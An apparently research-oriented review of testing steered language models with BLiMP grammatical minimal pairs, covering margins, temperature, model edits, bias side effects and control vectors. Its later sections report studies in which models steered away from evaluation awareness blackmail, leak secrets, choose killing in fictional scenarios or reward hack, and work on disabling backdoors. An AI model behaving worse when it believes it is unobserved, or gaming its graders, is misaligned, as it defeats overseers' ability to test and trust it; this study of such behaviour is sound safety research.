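The temperature τ is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even and lowering it makes them less even, but the ranking of possible next tokens stays the same. Temperature is therefore a good example of how confidence can change without a change in the model's knowledge.

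Temperature can still change BLiMP scores. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) found that adjusting it could raise accuracy on some parts of BLiMP by more than 10%. The paper proposed reporting each model's accuracy at its best temperature, which takes almost no extra computing because the logits are already available.

That result comes from masked models, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. Chatbots and nearly all steered models are causal models, which predict each token from the earlier ones. *GPT or BERT* (2024) found that choosing the temperature improved accuracy by about 2% on average with masked scoring but had very little effect with causal scoring.

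The formula suggests why. The critical words a and b follow the same opening, so the denominators are equal and cancel when each word is a single token:

log p(a | c) − log p(b | c) = (z_a − z_b)/τ

A higher temperature makes this part of the margin smaller but can't change its sign. The words after the critical one have different contexts in the two sentences, so their denominators don't cancel, and their part of the margin can rise or fall.

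This invented example shows how a verdict can flip. Suppose the critical word contributes +1.0 to the margin and one more word follows. After the ungrammatical verb, the final word has a probability of 0.5, and a single alternative has the other 0.5. After the grammatical verb, the final word has a probability of 0.3, and seven alternatives have 0.1 each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
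| Critical word | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Following word | log(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 | log(0.20/0.50) = −0.92 |
| Margin | 0.49 | −0.42 |

The model's answer changes from right to wrong, even though it ranks the possible words in the same order at every position. Judging by the causal results, such reversals are uncommon or mostly balance out.

This problem affects margins much more than accuracy. Doubling the temperature halves the critical-word part of every margin, which would look like serious damage in a measure of margin shifts. Steering could easily have a similar effect. In the earlier rescaling example, an edit shrank all the readings at right angles to it by 22%. If that happened just before the output, and the edit itself favoured no token, it would be the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.28. The verb's contribution to the margin in the casserole example would fall from 4.7 to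 3.7 without any change in the model's ability to handle agreement.

To detect this, researchers can score the unsteered model at several temperatures and check whether any of them reproduces the steered model's margins. Raising the temperature shrinks the critical-word part of every margin by the same proportion, at least for single-token words. If steering halves the margins for "ever" but leaves the agreement margins unchanged, flatter probabilities can't explain the difference.

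### Where models stand now

Few studies publish BLiMP scores for each phenomenon. The table shows the original results for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, next to the scores of individual human judges.

| Phenomenon | What it tests | GPT-2 Large | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | "girls ... themselves" | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | "that chair" | 93.3% | 92.2% |
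| Subject-verb agreement | "casseroles disgust" | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Ellipsis | Leaving out a repeated noun | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Irregular forms | "broke" and "broken" | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Question words and the gaps they leave | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Control and raising | "bound to be", but not "unable to be", after "there was" | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| Binding | What "himself" can refer to | 80.1% | 87.3% |
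| Negative polarity items | Where "ever" can appear | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Argument structure | Which verbs take which objects | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | Where "at most" and "every" can appear | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Island effects | What can't move to the front | 70.6% | 84.9% |

Other studies find much the same order of difficulty. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers published up to July 2025, 11 of which gave scores by phenomenon. The median model got more than 85% right on every kind of agreement, but less than 75% on binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. The best model matched or beat humans in 7 of 11 categories. These medians describe the models that researchers studied, including some very small ones, so they are a better guide to which phenomena are hard than to how well current models do.

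Overall accuracy has hardly risen since GPT-2. Scoring whole sentences, Ide and colleagues got 79.6% for Llama 3 70B, 80.4% for Qwen2 57B and 82.5% for Mixtral 8x7B. Hardy and Padó got 74% to 75% for three sizes of Gemma 3 and 76% and 79% for two sizes of Qwen 3.5, compared with 80% for the smallest GPT-2. (They ran these models with sparse autoencoders attached, which may have lowered the scores a little.)

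Models' grammar may have improved even if the raw scores don't show it. Hu and colleagues note that language models almost always write grammatical sentences. Ide and colleagues got much better results from some models by asking whether each sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This raised Qwen2's score from 80.4% to 89.0%, though it lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 from 79.6% to 73.6%. Many of the remaining errors in the raw scores probably come from unusual words, odd meanings and unequal sentence lengths. The question-and-answer method isn't a good substitute in a steering test, because steering could change how a model answers questions without changing its grammar.

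A steered model's scores should therefore be compared, pair by pair, with the same model's unsteered scores, and its absolute accuracy matters much less. Accuracy on agreement has the most room to fall, but it will barely change until the damage is severe, so small effects will show up only in the margins. Accuracy on islands and quantifiers probably responds to smaller disturbances because more pairs have margins near zero, but a model at 70% can lose only 20 points before it reaches chance.

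Harder versions of a rule that models know well may be the most useful. Ide and colleagues tested agreement with a distracting noun in between, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". Average accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 94.5% when nothing came between the subject and the verb. They also found that models struggled when the ungrammatical sentence has the same words in a different order, as in the island example about bikes. Average accuracy on these paradigms was 71.6%, against 87.9% on the others, a much larger gap than the one between 83.1% and 89.7% for humans. (These averages cover their two best methods, so they aren't directly comparable with whole-sentence scores.)

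### Suites for other languages

Researchers have built similar suites for several other languages, including Russian, Dutch and Chinese, which has at least three (CLiMP, SLING and ZhoBLiMP). Most follow BLiMP's approach, but *JBLiMP* (Someya and Oseki) takes its 331 Japanese pairs from articles in linguistics journals. This lets it cover more complex phenomena, but leaves only about 30 pairs for each of its 11 categories.

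These suites could matter for steering because damage may be worse outside English. Yang and colleagues found that one vector reduced fluency more than twice as much in four other languages as in English. Models are also weaker in many languages before any steering. Graichen and colleagues analyzed results from outside the standard benchmarks for 113 languages and found that accuracy on syntax fell by about 7 points with each step down a scale of how much data and software a language has.

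## Have minimal pairs registered damage from changes inside a model?

No published study appears to have run BLiMP or a similar suite on a model steered with a safety vector. Even broad evaluations of steering rely on a judge model to assess grammar. Yang and colleagues use 15 measures, but the only one for language quality is the judge's fluency score. AxBench, an earlier benchmark they build on, checks for side effects only on fluency and on whether a response follows the instruction.

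The nearest evidence comes from researchers who ran minimal pairs on models they had changed by means other than steering, such as amplifying attention heads or replacing part of the architecture. Some researchers have also steered models and tested them on controlled material about stereotypes rather than grammar.

### Amplifying three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) came closest to the missing experiment in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They edited the activations of Pythia 1B, a small base model, while it scored BLiMP sentences.

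To decide what to edit, the researchers looked for the parts of the model that connect a question word to the gap it leaves. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". They ran one sentence through the model but replaced the output of a single part with that part's output from the other sentence. If the next-word prediction then moves towards one that fits the other sentence, the part carries information about the question word. Only a few of the model's 128 attention heads had much effect, and the same three stood out across the seven sentence types.

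They then multiplied the output of these three heads by a factor k between 0.8 and 1.5. If a head normally adds the vector a to the residual stream x, the edited activation is

x' = x + ka = (x + a) + (k − 1)a

A factor of 1.5 therefore adds half of the head's usual output. This is similar to adding a steering vector, except that the added vector varies by token and is small wherever the head's output is small.

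On BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms, accuracy mostly rose steadily as the factor scaling the heads went from 0.8 to 1.5, unless it was already near 100%. Weakening the heads by 20% was thus enough to lower accuracy on most of these paradigms, although it raised accuracy on one. Amplifying the heads also raised accuracy on islands, binding, negative polarity items and quantifiers, none of which the researchers had used to choose the heads. Subject-verb agreement improved only in sentences with a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb, which supports using harder versions of familiar rules in a steering test.

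So BLiMP accuracy can detect an edit to about 2% of a model's attention heads, including the edit's effects on other kinds of grammar. Most of these effects were improvements, which a check for falling scores alone would have missed. The result may be a best case, though. Kumon and Yanaka scaled only three heads, picked for their importance to grammar, so the experiment doesn't show how much scaling three other heads would change BLiMP scores.

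In the search for heads, the researchers also found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever". Different parts of the model mattered depending on whether the licensing word was a negation like "no", a conditional "if" or a superlative. An edit could therefore disrupt "ever" after "if" but leave "ever" after "no" intact, and a test with only one paradigm for these words might miss the damage.

### Probabilities that move when choices don't

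Researchers first used minimal pairs for this kind of work in model editing, where they alter a few neurons or weights to try to change a fact the model has learned. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the same methods could edit grammar. They used BLiMP pairs because a grammatical error has one clear correction, unlike a false fact, which has many alternatives.

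In BERT, a masked model, they found one neuron that contributed to predicting "this" and "that" and another that contributed to "these" and "those". They set these neurons to zero and tested the model on pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The edit changed the probabilities of the determiners, but it had only a limited effect on which one BERT preferred. Accuracy would have shown little here, while the preference margin would have shown a change. (The change in grammar was the purpose of the edit, so this is evidence about the sensitivity of minimal pairs and not about side effects.)

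Hardy and Padó report enough detail to calculate the margin shifts. They tested whether language models have internal detectors for grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of six models into features, then looked for features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones. They set the highest-ranking features to zero (15 in GPT-2) and scored the sentences again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features.

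If the chosen features detect errors, switching them off should meet three criteria:

- The ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than with random features.
- The average log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and no differently than with random features.
- The ungrammatical sentences come out ahead of the grammatical ones, and by more than with random features.

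The first criterion held for 6 to 13 of the 13 phenomena, depending on the model. The second usually failed, because the edit also changed the probability of the grammatical sentences. All three criteria held at the same layer for one phenomenon in GPT-2 and for none in the other five models. Hardy and Padó conclude that these models have no cleanly separate detectors for errors, and that the features they found also carry information about sentences in general.

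The third criterion is hard to interpret. Its formula compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after the edit without subtracting their values from before it. A phenomenon can therefore meet part of the criterion because the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences all along. For negative polarity items, GPT-2 favoured the ungrammatical sentence by an average of about 3.9 with the chosen features switched off and about 3.8 with random ones switched off.

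The changes in each sentence's log-probability avoid this problem. The margin shift is the change for the grammatical sentence minus the change for the ungrammatical one:

| Phenomenon in GPT-2 | Change, grammatical | Change, ungrammatical | Margin shift | Margin shift, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.20 | +0.59 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| Quantifiers | +0.13 | +0.44 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
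| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Negative polarity items | +0.17 | +0.25 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.23 | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Island effects | −0.73 | −0.80 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

Switching off the chosen features moved the average margin by at least 0.06 for nine of the 13 phenomena, while switching off random features moved it by no more than about 0.01 for any of them. Even the largest shift, −0.39, makes the grammatical sentence about a third less probable relative to the ungrammatical one, which would reverse the model's choice only in pairs that were already close. Averaged over many pairs, however, a shift of this size is clearly distinguishable from the control.

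The contrast looks sharper than it should for two reasons. For each phenomenon, Hardy and Padó reported the layer that met the most criteria, which tends to favour layers with large effects. Editing the random features also changed the log-probability of either kind of sentence much less, by at most 0.07 compared with up to 0.80 for the chosen features, so the chosen features' larger margin shifts may partly reflect a larger disturbance.

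Both versions of the island sentences became much less probable, by 0.73 and 0.80, but most of this change cancelled and the margin rose by only 0.06. That is appropriate for a test of grammar, but the margin was far worse at detecting whether the edit had disturbed the model at all than the plain log-probability of the grammatical sentences, which is what perplexity measures.

### Minimal pairs next to other tests

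Comparing minimal pairs with another test on the same changed models helps show whether minimal pairs are a sensitive test. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) allows this comparison. LayerNorm is a common version of the step that rescales activations before each block. Verma replaced it with a function that squeezes each number into a fixed range, and trained models from scratch with and without the replacement on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

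The replacement made the models worse at predicting text. Verma also tested them on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a story passage, and on three BLiMP paradigms, all of them about agreement. Each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Model size (parameters) | LAMBADA, with LayerNorm | LAMBADA, replaced | BLiMP, with LayerNorm | BLiMP, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
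| 64 million | 4.3% | 0.2% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| 124 million | 5.1% | 1.3% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| 354 million | 4.9% | 1.6% | 75.8% | 75.2% |

Verma describes this as a 3- to 22-fold loss of accuracy on LAMBADA, against a loss of 0.6 to 6.0 percentage points on BLiMP. When both losses are measured in percentage points, BLiMP fell more than LAMBADA on the smallest models and by about the same amount on the middle ones. The 22-fold loss, which makes BLiMP look far less sensitive, is a drop from about 22 correct answers to 1 in a set of 500 passages.

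How well a test detects damage depends on the size of the drop in score relative to the noise. BLiMP has an advantage here because Verma used 3,000 BLiMP pairs per model but only 500 LAMBADA passages. By a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent, the drop on the smallest models is about 9 standard errors on BLiMP and 8 on LAMBADA. On the middle ones it is about 6 on both. On the largest models it is about 5 on LAMBADA but only 1 on BLiMP, so BLiMP missed damage that LAMBADA registered clearly. Verma's main measure, the loss on held-out text, was also 13% worse for the largest models.

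A ceiling effect can't explain why the pairs missed the damage, since the models with LayerNorm got only 76% of them right. A more likely reason is that all three paradigms test agreement, which models generally handle better than other kinds of grammar. The margins may also have shrunk without reversing the model's preference in many pairs, which accuracy wouldn't show.

A different change to the architecture had its largest effects outside agreement. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compares a standard model with one whose feed-forward layers use fuzzy logic, including an operation for negation. The fuzzy-logic model's lower BLiMP score was the only robust difference between the two on tests other than the training task. It trailed by 1.9 points at first and by 3.3 points after a second pass through the training data.

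The changes on individual paradigms were much larger than these averages. The altered model did worse on 36 of the 67 paradigms, better on 22 and the same on 9. Its accuracy was 31 points lower on one island paradigm, 25 points lower on another and 18 points lower on one about negative polarity items. It was 23 points higher on a paradigm that tests whether "only" can license words like "ever". Testing only three agreement paradigms would probably have missed most of these changes, and so would a single score for the whole suite if the gains had been a little larger.

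Both experiments changed the models before training. A model can learn to work around an unusual component, so the differences that remain after training may understate how disruptive it would be to insert that component into a trained model. Steering gives the model no chance to adapt, so a disturbance of the same size might damage grammar more than these results suggest.

Like steering, compression changes a model that has already been trained. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, and pruning sets some of them to zero. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula et al., 2026) reports that scores for syntax, morphology and discourse fell when models of up to 14 billion parameters were compressed without retraining. Those scores came from a simple classifier trained to read linguistic properties from the activations, so they test whether the information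 is still easy to extract, not whether the model still prefers the grammatical sentence.

### Side effects in tests of social bias

Researchers who study social bias have run controlled tests on steered models. These tests concern stereotypes instead of grammar, but the researchers also have to separate the intended effect of steering from its side effects.

Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

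For example, suppose a model chooses a stereotyped completion 50% of the time, a counter-stereotyped one 30% and an unrelated one 20%. Steering then shifts 15 percentage points from unrelated completions to counter-stereotyped ones. A score based on the counter-stereotyped share would rise from 30% to 45%, which looks like a large reduction in bias, but the model would still choose the stereotyped completion 50% of the time.

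Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so that an edit aimed at one behaviour also affects others. If they are right, this matters for grammar tests too, because most minimal-pair evidence comes from pretrained models, while most safety steering is applied to fine-tuned ones.

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by replacing stereotypes with nonsense. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) measures this in models retrained to forget certain knowledge by altering their internal representations. The test, StereoSet, offers the model a stereotyped word, a counter-stereotyped word and an unrelated word:

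| Zephyr 7B | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7% | 35.8% | 11.5% |
| First edit | 47.7% | 40.2% | 12.1% |
| Second edit | 45.6% | 37.6% | 16.8% |

The second edit does better on the stereotyped share, but about three quarters of what it took from stereotyped words went to unrelated words. The first edit moved nearly all of its reduction to counter-stereotyped words.

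Steering at run time can have a similar effect. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) uses BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups in which one possible answer is that the information is unknown. On questions about gender identity, an ordinary steering vector lowered the preference for stereotyped answers by 0.144, but it also raised the probability of "unknown" by 0.261. A vector designed to avoid this lowered the preference by nearly as much, 0.117, and raised the probability of "unknown" by only 0.030. Most of the increase in "unknown" from the ordinary vector was therefore unnecessary for reducing the bias.

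In all of these cases, the side effect became visible because the test had a third option. A grammatical minimal pair has only two sentences, so the margin between their log-probabilities can't show that steering has moved probability away from both. The separate log-probabilities can show this, as they did for the island sentences in GPT-2. Recording them takes no extra computation, since the margin is calculated from them.

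Controlled sentences can also show whether changing a model's behaviour on one target affects related ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which also uses StereoSet, reports that reducing one social bias can make others worse. The grammatical equivalent would be an edit that improves results on one paradigm and worsens them on another, as happened with the fuzzy-logic architecture.

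### From these changes to steering vectors

The edits that most clearly changed margins or BLiMP scores targeted grammar. Kumon and Yanaka scaled heads that track question words, and Hardy and Padó switched off features that respond to errors. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy doesn't target grammar, and its effect on grammar could be much smaller or absent. These experiments show that minimal pairs can register a disturbance to grammar, but they give little evidence about how often safety steering causes one.

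Whether steering could damage a model's grammar depends partly on how the model represents grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a grammaticality direction in 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They computed this direction, θ, by subtracting the mean activation for ungrammatical sentences from the mean for grammatical ones. Researchers build many steering vectors the same way, as a difference of means. After centring the activations, Li and Kim classified a new sentence as grammatical if its activation had a positive projection on θ. The method worked on grammatical phenomena that they hadn't used to compute θ, and to some degree on other languages. Related properties, such as a sentence's plausibility, couldn't fully explain the result.

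If a safety vector overlapped with θ, steering could shift many grammatical phenomena at once. This is compatible with Hardy and Padó's failure to find separate error detectors, because a single direction can summarize information spread over many features. As with other behaviours, a small overlap would be a poor reason to skip the test, especially since Li and Kim took their activations from the last layer and most steering happens in earlier layers.

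There is at least good evidence that a fixed steering vector can break a model's language. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. Broca's aphasia makes speech fragmented and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers gave language models transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. For each type of aphasia, they built a difference-of-means vector from the models' activations on transcripts of patients and of speakers without aphasia.

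They added each vector at one layer while the model told the same story. They tried strengths from 0.1 to 4 times the size of a typical activation, looking for the smallest that made the output resemble the intended type of aphasia. They assessed the output with a classifier trained on the transcripts, and two experts also labelled the steered responses. The classifier had a separate category for machine failures, such as endless loops and stray brackets, because earlier attempts to imitate aphasia by damaging a model had mostly produced those.

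The vectors for the two disorders pointed in very similar directions, even though the disorders affect language so differently. This is another case where the cosine between two vectors poorly predicts their effects.

These vectors would be a good test of a grammar suite. Adding the Broca vector should reduce the preference margins, ideally at strengths too low for a reader to notice anything wrong. The Wernicke vector might leave them almost unchanged. When the researchers added it to Qwen 3.5 9B, the model produced a fluent story that had little to do with Cinderella. Such a model could still assign a much higher probability to "The cats annoy Tim" than to "The cats annoys Tim".

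## How can damage by one vector be told from the effect of any edit?

Suppose a vector against sycophancy lowers a model's average preference margin by 0.3. The cause could be particular to that vector, such as overlap with the features that mark a noun as plural. Or any edit of that size might lower the margin by about 0.3, in which case only a weaker edit would help, not a better sycophancy vector. To find out which, researchers repeat the test with control vectors, applied in the same way but with no intended connection to the target behaviour.

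### Gaussian vectors and unrelated contrasts

The simplest control is a Gaussian vector. A program draws each entry of a vector g from a normal distribution, then scales the result to the length of the steering vector v:

r = ‖v‖ g / ‖g‖

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given feature. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, so an edit of size 8 in a random direction changes the feature's reading by only about 0.13.

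The other common control is a contrast vector for an unrelated topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the example of subtracting the activations for "The train left the station" from those for "The train arrived at the station", or the reverse. (The card calls these vectors random, but they come from real sentences.)

Contrast vectors are usually a stricter control than Gaussian vectors, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the difference between two real sentences tends to lie in the directions that vary most. Nguyen and colleagues measure collateral damage as vᵀΣv for an edit v of length 1. This measure adds up to 1 over any full set of perpendicular directions, so a random direction in d dimensions scores 1/d on average. If ten directions out of 4,000 accounted for half the total, an edit along one of those ten would score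 0.05 on average, 200 times the average of 0.00025 for a random edit. A safety vector that does more damage than Gaussian controls may therefore be no worse than any other vector built from text.

### Controls that did little

In Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix, random directions moved the judged scores by about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering three layers along the difference between evaluation and deployment contexts changed the results on three tasks, and matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects.

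Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6 used the harder kind of control. Its aim was to find out whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested. Anthropic computed four contrast vectors at every layer, mostly from prompts that did or did not indicate a test:

- One averaged over a variety of system prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, in which Hua and colleagues had trained a model to behave differently under evaluation.
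- The second used the same system prompts followed by a generic user message.
- The third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having a conversation.
- The fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one.

Anthropic then suppressed each vector at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest edit that kept strange output negligible. In automated audits, suppressing the third vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test. Suppressing the other three vectors or the unrelated controls had substantially smaller effects.

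This is reasonable evidence that the third vector did something the controls didn't. But the largest of four effects will often look large by chance, so it should be compared with the largest effect among at least four controls. The weak results from the other three vectors also show that a vector's label predicts its effect poorly.

### Controls that did a lot

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its Model Transparency team, run by Joseph Bloom, repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The team used a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail.

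*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith) describes one control vector that contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail and often said that it was being evaluated. The publisher labels this news article as AI-generated, so these details are less reliable than the team's own account would be.

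The team also monitored maths and tool use to check that steering didn't severely degrade the model. Some effects didn't grow steadily with strength, so a control's effect at one strength may be a misleading guide to its effect at another. The researchers nevertheless believed that Anthropic's experiments probably detected real changes in behaviour under evaluation.

The result seems to support using more unrelated vectors as a baseline, although Smith advises labs to rely on them less because they aren't neutral. If a vector about moving a book between shelves can change the blackmail rate, then a change of that size is weak evidence about awareness of testing, and nobody would know this without the control. The result does rule out treating one unrelated vector as equivalent to no steering.

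A smaller, informal test found that even a Gaussian vector can have a large effect. In 2026, researchers built a steering vector for Qwen 3.6 27B from 270 pairs of prompts, which said either that a script would grade the answer or that a person would. Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to kill someone in a fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another. A commenter on the work then made a similar vector from 48 tasks and compared the original with a Gaussian vector of the same length. These are the results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3:

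| Measure | Grading vector, − / + | Gaussian vector, − / + |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of killing | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Rate of leaking | 0.34 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.48 |
| Reward hacking gap | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 0.881 / 0.796 | 0.853 / 0.857 |

(Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a grading rule at the expense of the task. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.)

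Reversing the sign of the Gaussian vector changed the leaking rate by 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the grading vector. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 runs per setting. If so, the 0.46 difference is almost six standard errors, too large to be chance variation between runs. The Gaussian vector's 0.18 difference in the killing rate is less than two standard errors and could easily be noise. On the other two measures, the Gaussian vector had almost no effect, while the grading vector had a clear one.

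The test shows that a control can be nearly harmless on one measure and disruptive on another, even in the same model at the same strength. The commenter called the work rushed and tried only one Gaussian vector, so the test can't show how often random directions have such effects.

The same commenter pointed out that the original prompts varied two things at once, since the script checked whether the answer was correct while the person rated how good it was. To separate these, the commenter built one vector for who does the grading and another for what earns a high grade, and removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering from −0.3 to +0.3 with the vector for what earns a high grade raised the rate of killing from 0.22 to 0.92, an increase as large as the original grading vector's. The vector for who does the grading raised it from 0.32 to 0.74. The effect was therefore not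 specific to automated grading, and the Gaussian control alone could not have shown this.

Controls can also show that a steering method doesn't work. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They built a vector from questions that earlier research had used to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A vector built from the trigger itself worked better.

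### Why the results conflict

The difference in controls explains part of the disagreement, since the shelf vector came from real sentences while Ong and colleagues used random directions. It can't explain the Gaussian vector's effect on leaking.

The tests also differ in what they average over. Ong and colleagues averaged over 96 varied prompts, and a random vector that raises the score on one prompt may lower it on another. A blackmail test runs much the same scenario many times. If a random vector happens to push the model towards blackmail in that scenario, it does so in every run, so more runs give a more precise estimate of that chance effect but don't average it out.

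Rates, like BLiMP accuracy, also change most when the model is close to undecided. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of misbehaving on a single choice, a rate of 50% rises to 73%, but a rate of 0.7% rises only to 1.8%.

Grammar suites are somewhere in between. The effect of a push towards particular nouns or verbs should mostly average out over a paradigm's 1,000 pairs, but a random vector that happens to affect the structure those pairs share could shift all of them together. The remedy is to use more control vectors, rather than more pairs from the same paradigm, and measure how much the vectors' results vary on each paradigm.

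### Matching by length

A control should be comparable in size to the edit it is compared with. For addition at one layer, both vectors need the same length and coefficient. When an edit covers several layers, as in Anthropic's experiment, the lengths should match at each layer, because two vectors of equal length in the middle layer may differ greatly in length near the output.

Matching the vector's length doesn't work for removal, where v always has length 1 and the size of the edit is the projection h·v. An activation of length 100 might have a projection of 30 on a refusal direction, but in 4,096 dimensions its projection on a random direction is typically only about 1.6. Removing the random direction would be a much smaller edit, and it would make almost any safety vector look destructive. A fairer control changes each activation by the same amount in the random direction:

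h' = h − (h·v) r, where r has length 1

Hardy and Padó's random features were also a poor match, since switching them off disturbed the model far less.

### Matching by KL divergence

Two edits of the same length can change the model's predictions by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead choose strengths that give the same KL divergence on neutral text. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the strength α:

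KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. For small edits, divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's strength. If a safety vector causes a divergence of 0.04 and a control of the same length causes 0.01, doubling the control's strength should therefore raise its divergence to about 0.04. This approximation breaks down for larger edits, so the matching strength has to be found by search.

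The two kinds of matching can lead to different conclusions, as in this invented example:

| Edit | Size | KL divergence | Average margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | 8 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Control matched by length | 8 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Control matched by KL divergence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.28 |

The safety vector does over four times as much damage to grammar as a control of the same length, so its direction matters. But it does hardly more damage than a control that disturbs ordinary predictions equally. The damage to grammar therefore appears to be part of a general disturbance, which a KL check would also have detected. A grammar suite would be most useful if the last control had shifted the margin by only −0.05, because the safety vector would then be doing damage to grammar that its KL divergence doesn't reveal.

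Matching by KL divergence can also hide real harm. Damage to grammar in ordinary text adds to the divergence, so strengthening the control until its divergence matches the safety vector's may make it do equal damage. The stronger control may also push activations further from their normal range than the safety vector does. Matching by length is therefore better for deciding whether a vector is unusually harmful, while matching by KL divergence helps explain the harm.

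### Arbitrary labels

Neither Gaussian vectors nor sentences about trains reproduce the format of the data behind a safety vector. A vector built from multiple-choice questions, for example, may carry traces of the answer letters or the layout of the prompt. An arbitrary-label control keeps the texts but scrambles which of them count as examples of the behaviour. With dᵢ for the difference in activations within pair i, and a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1 that has nothing to do with the behaviour, the control is

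c = (1/N) Σ sᵢ dᵢ

Choosing each pair's sign at random leaves some of the safety vector in the control. Suppose the differences for 100 pairs share a common part of length 10, and each also has variation of length 30 that is unrelated from pair to pair. The signs will typically average about 0.1 or −0.1, which leaves a common part of length 1, while the variation averages down to about 3. The control would then have a cosine of roughly 0.3 with the common part, enough to reproduce some of the real vector's effects. Giving exactly half of the pairs a plus sign and the other half a minus sign cancels the common part completely.

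The resulting vector still has to be scaled up, here more than threefold, to match the original vector's length. The scaling amplifies quirks of individual questions, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure with many different sign assignments.

### Changing the task instead of the vector

Another way to rule out a general effect is to keep the vector and change the task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models can detect a concept added to their activations. A model might answer "yes" only because the added vector makes it agree with everything. To check this, the researchers added the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no", and found that it did not answer "yes" more often.

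The equivalent for grammar is a set of pairs in which both sentences are grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats amuse Tim". Steering will change the model's preference between some of these too. If it changes these preferences about as much as those on the grammatical minimal pairs, it is probably changing word choices in general. A loss of grammatical preference is more likely if the pairs with two grammatical sentences change much less.

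Comparing a vector with controls cannot show how it produces its effect. This is a serious problem for audits that suppress a model's awareness of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that a change in safety behaviour might come from the loss of awareness, or directly from an overlap between the steering vector and refusal. It identifies neurons involved in both awareness and refusal. The problem matters less for grammar, where any change is unintended, however the vector causes it.

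### Controls for a grammar test

A grammar test should mainly compare the safety vector with unrelated contrast vectors of equal length, since Gaussian vectors alone are too weak a control. Gaussian vectors are still worth including because they show the effects of an edit's size apart from any particular meaning, such as a change in how the next block rescales the activation. Arbitrary-label controls matter most when the safety vector comes from texts in an unusual format.

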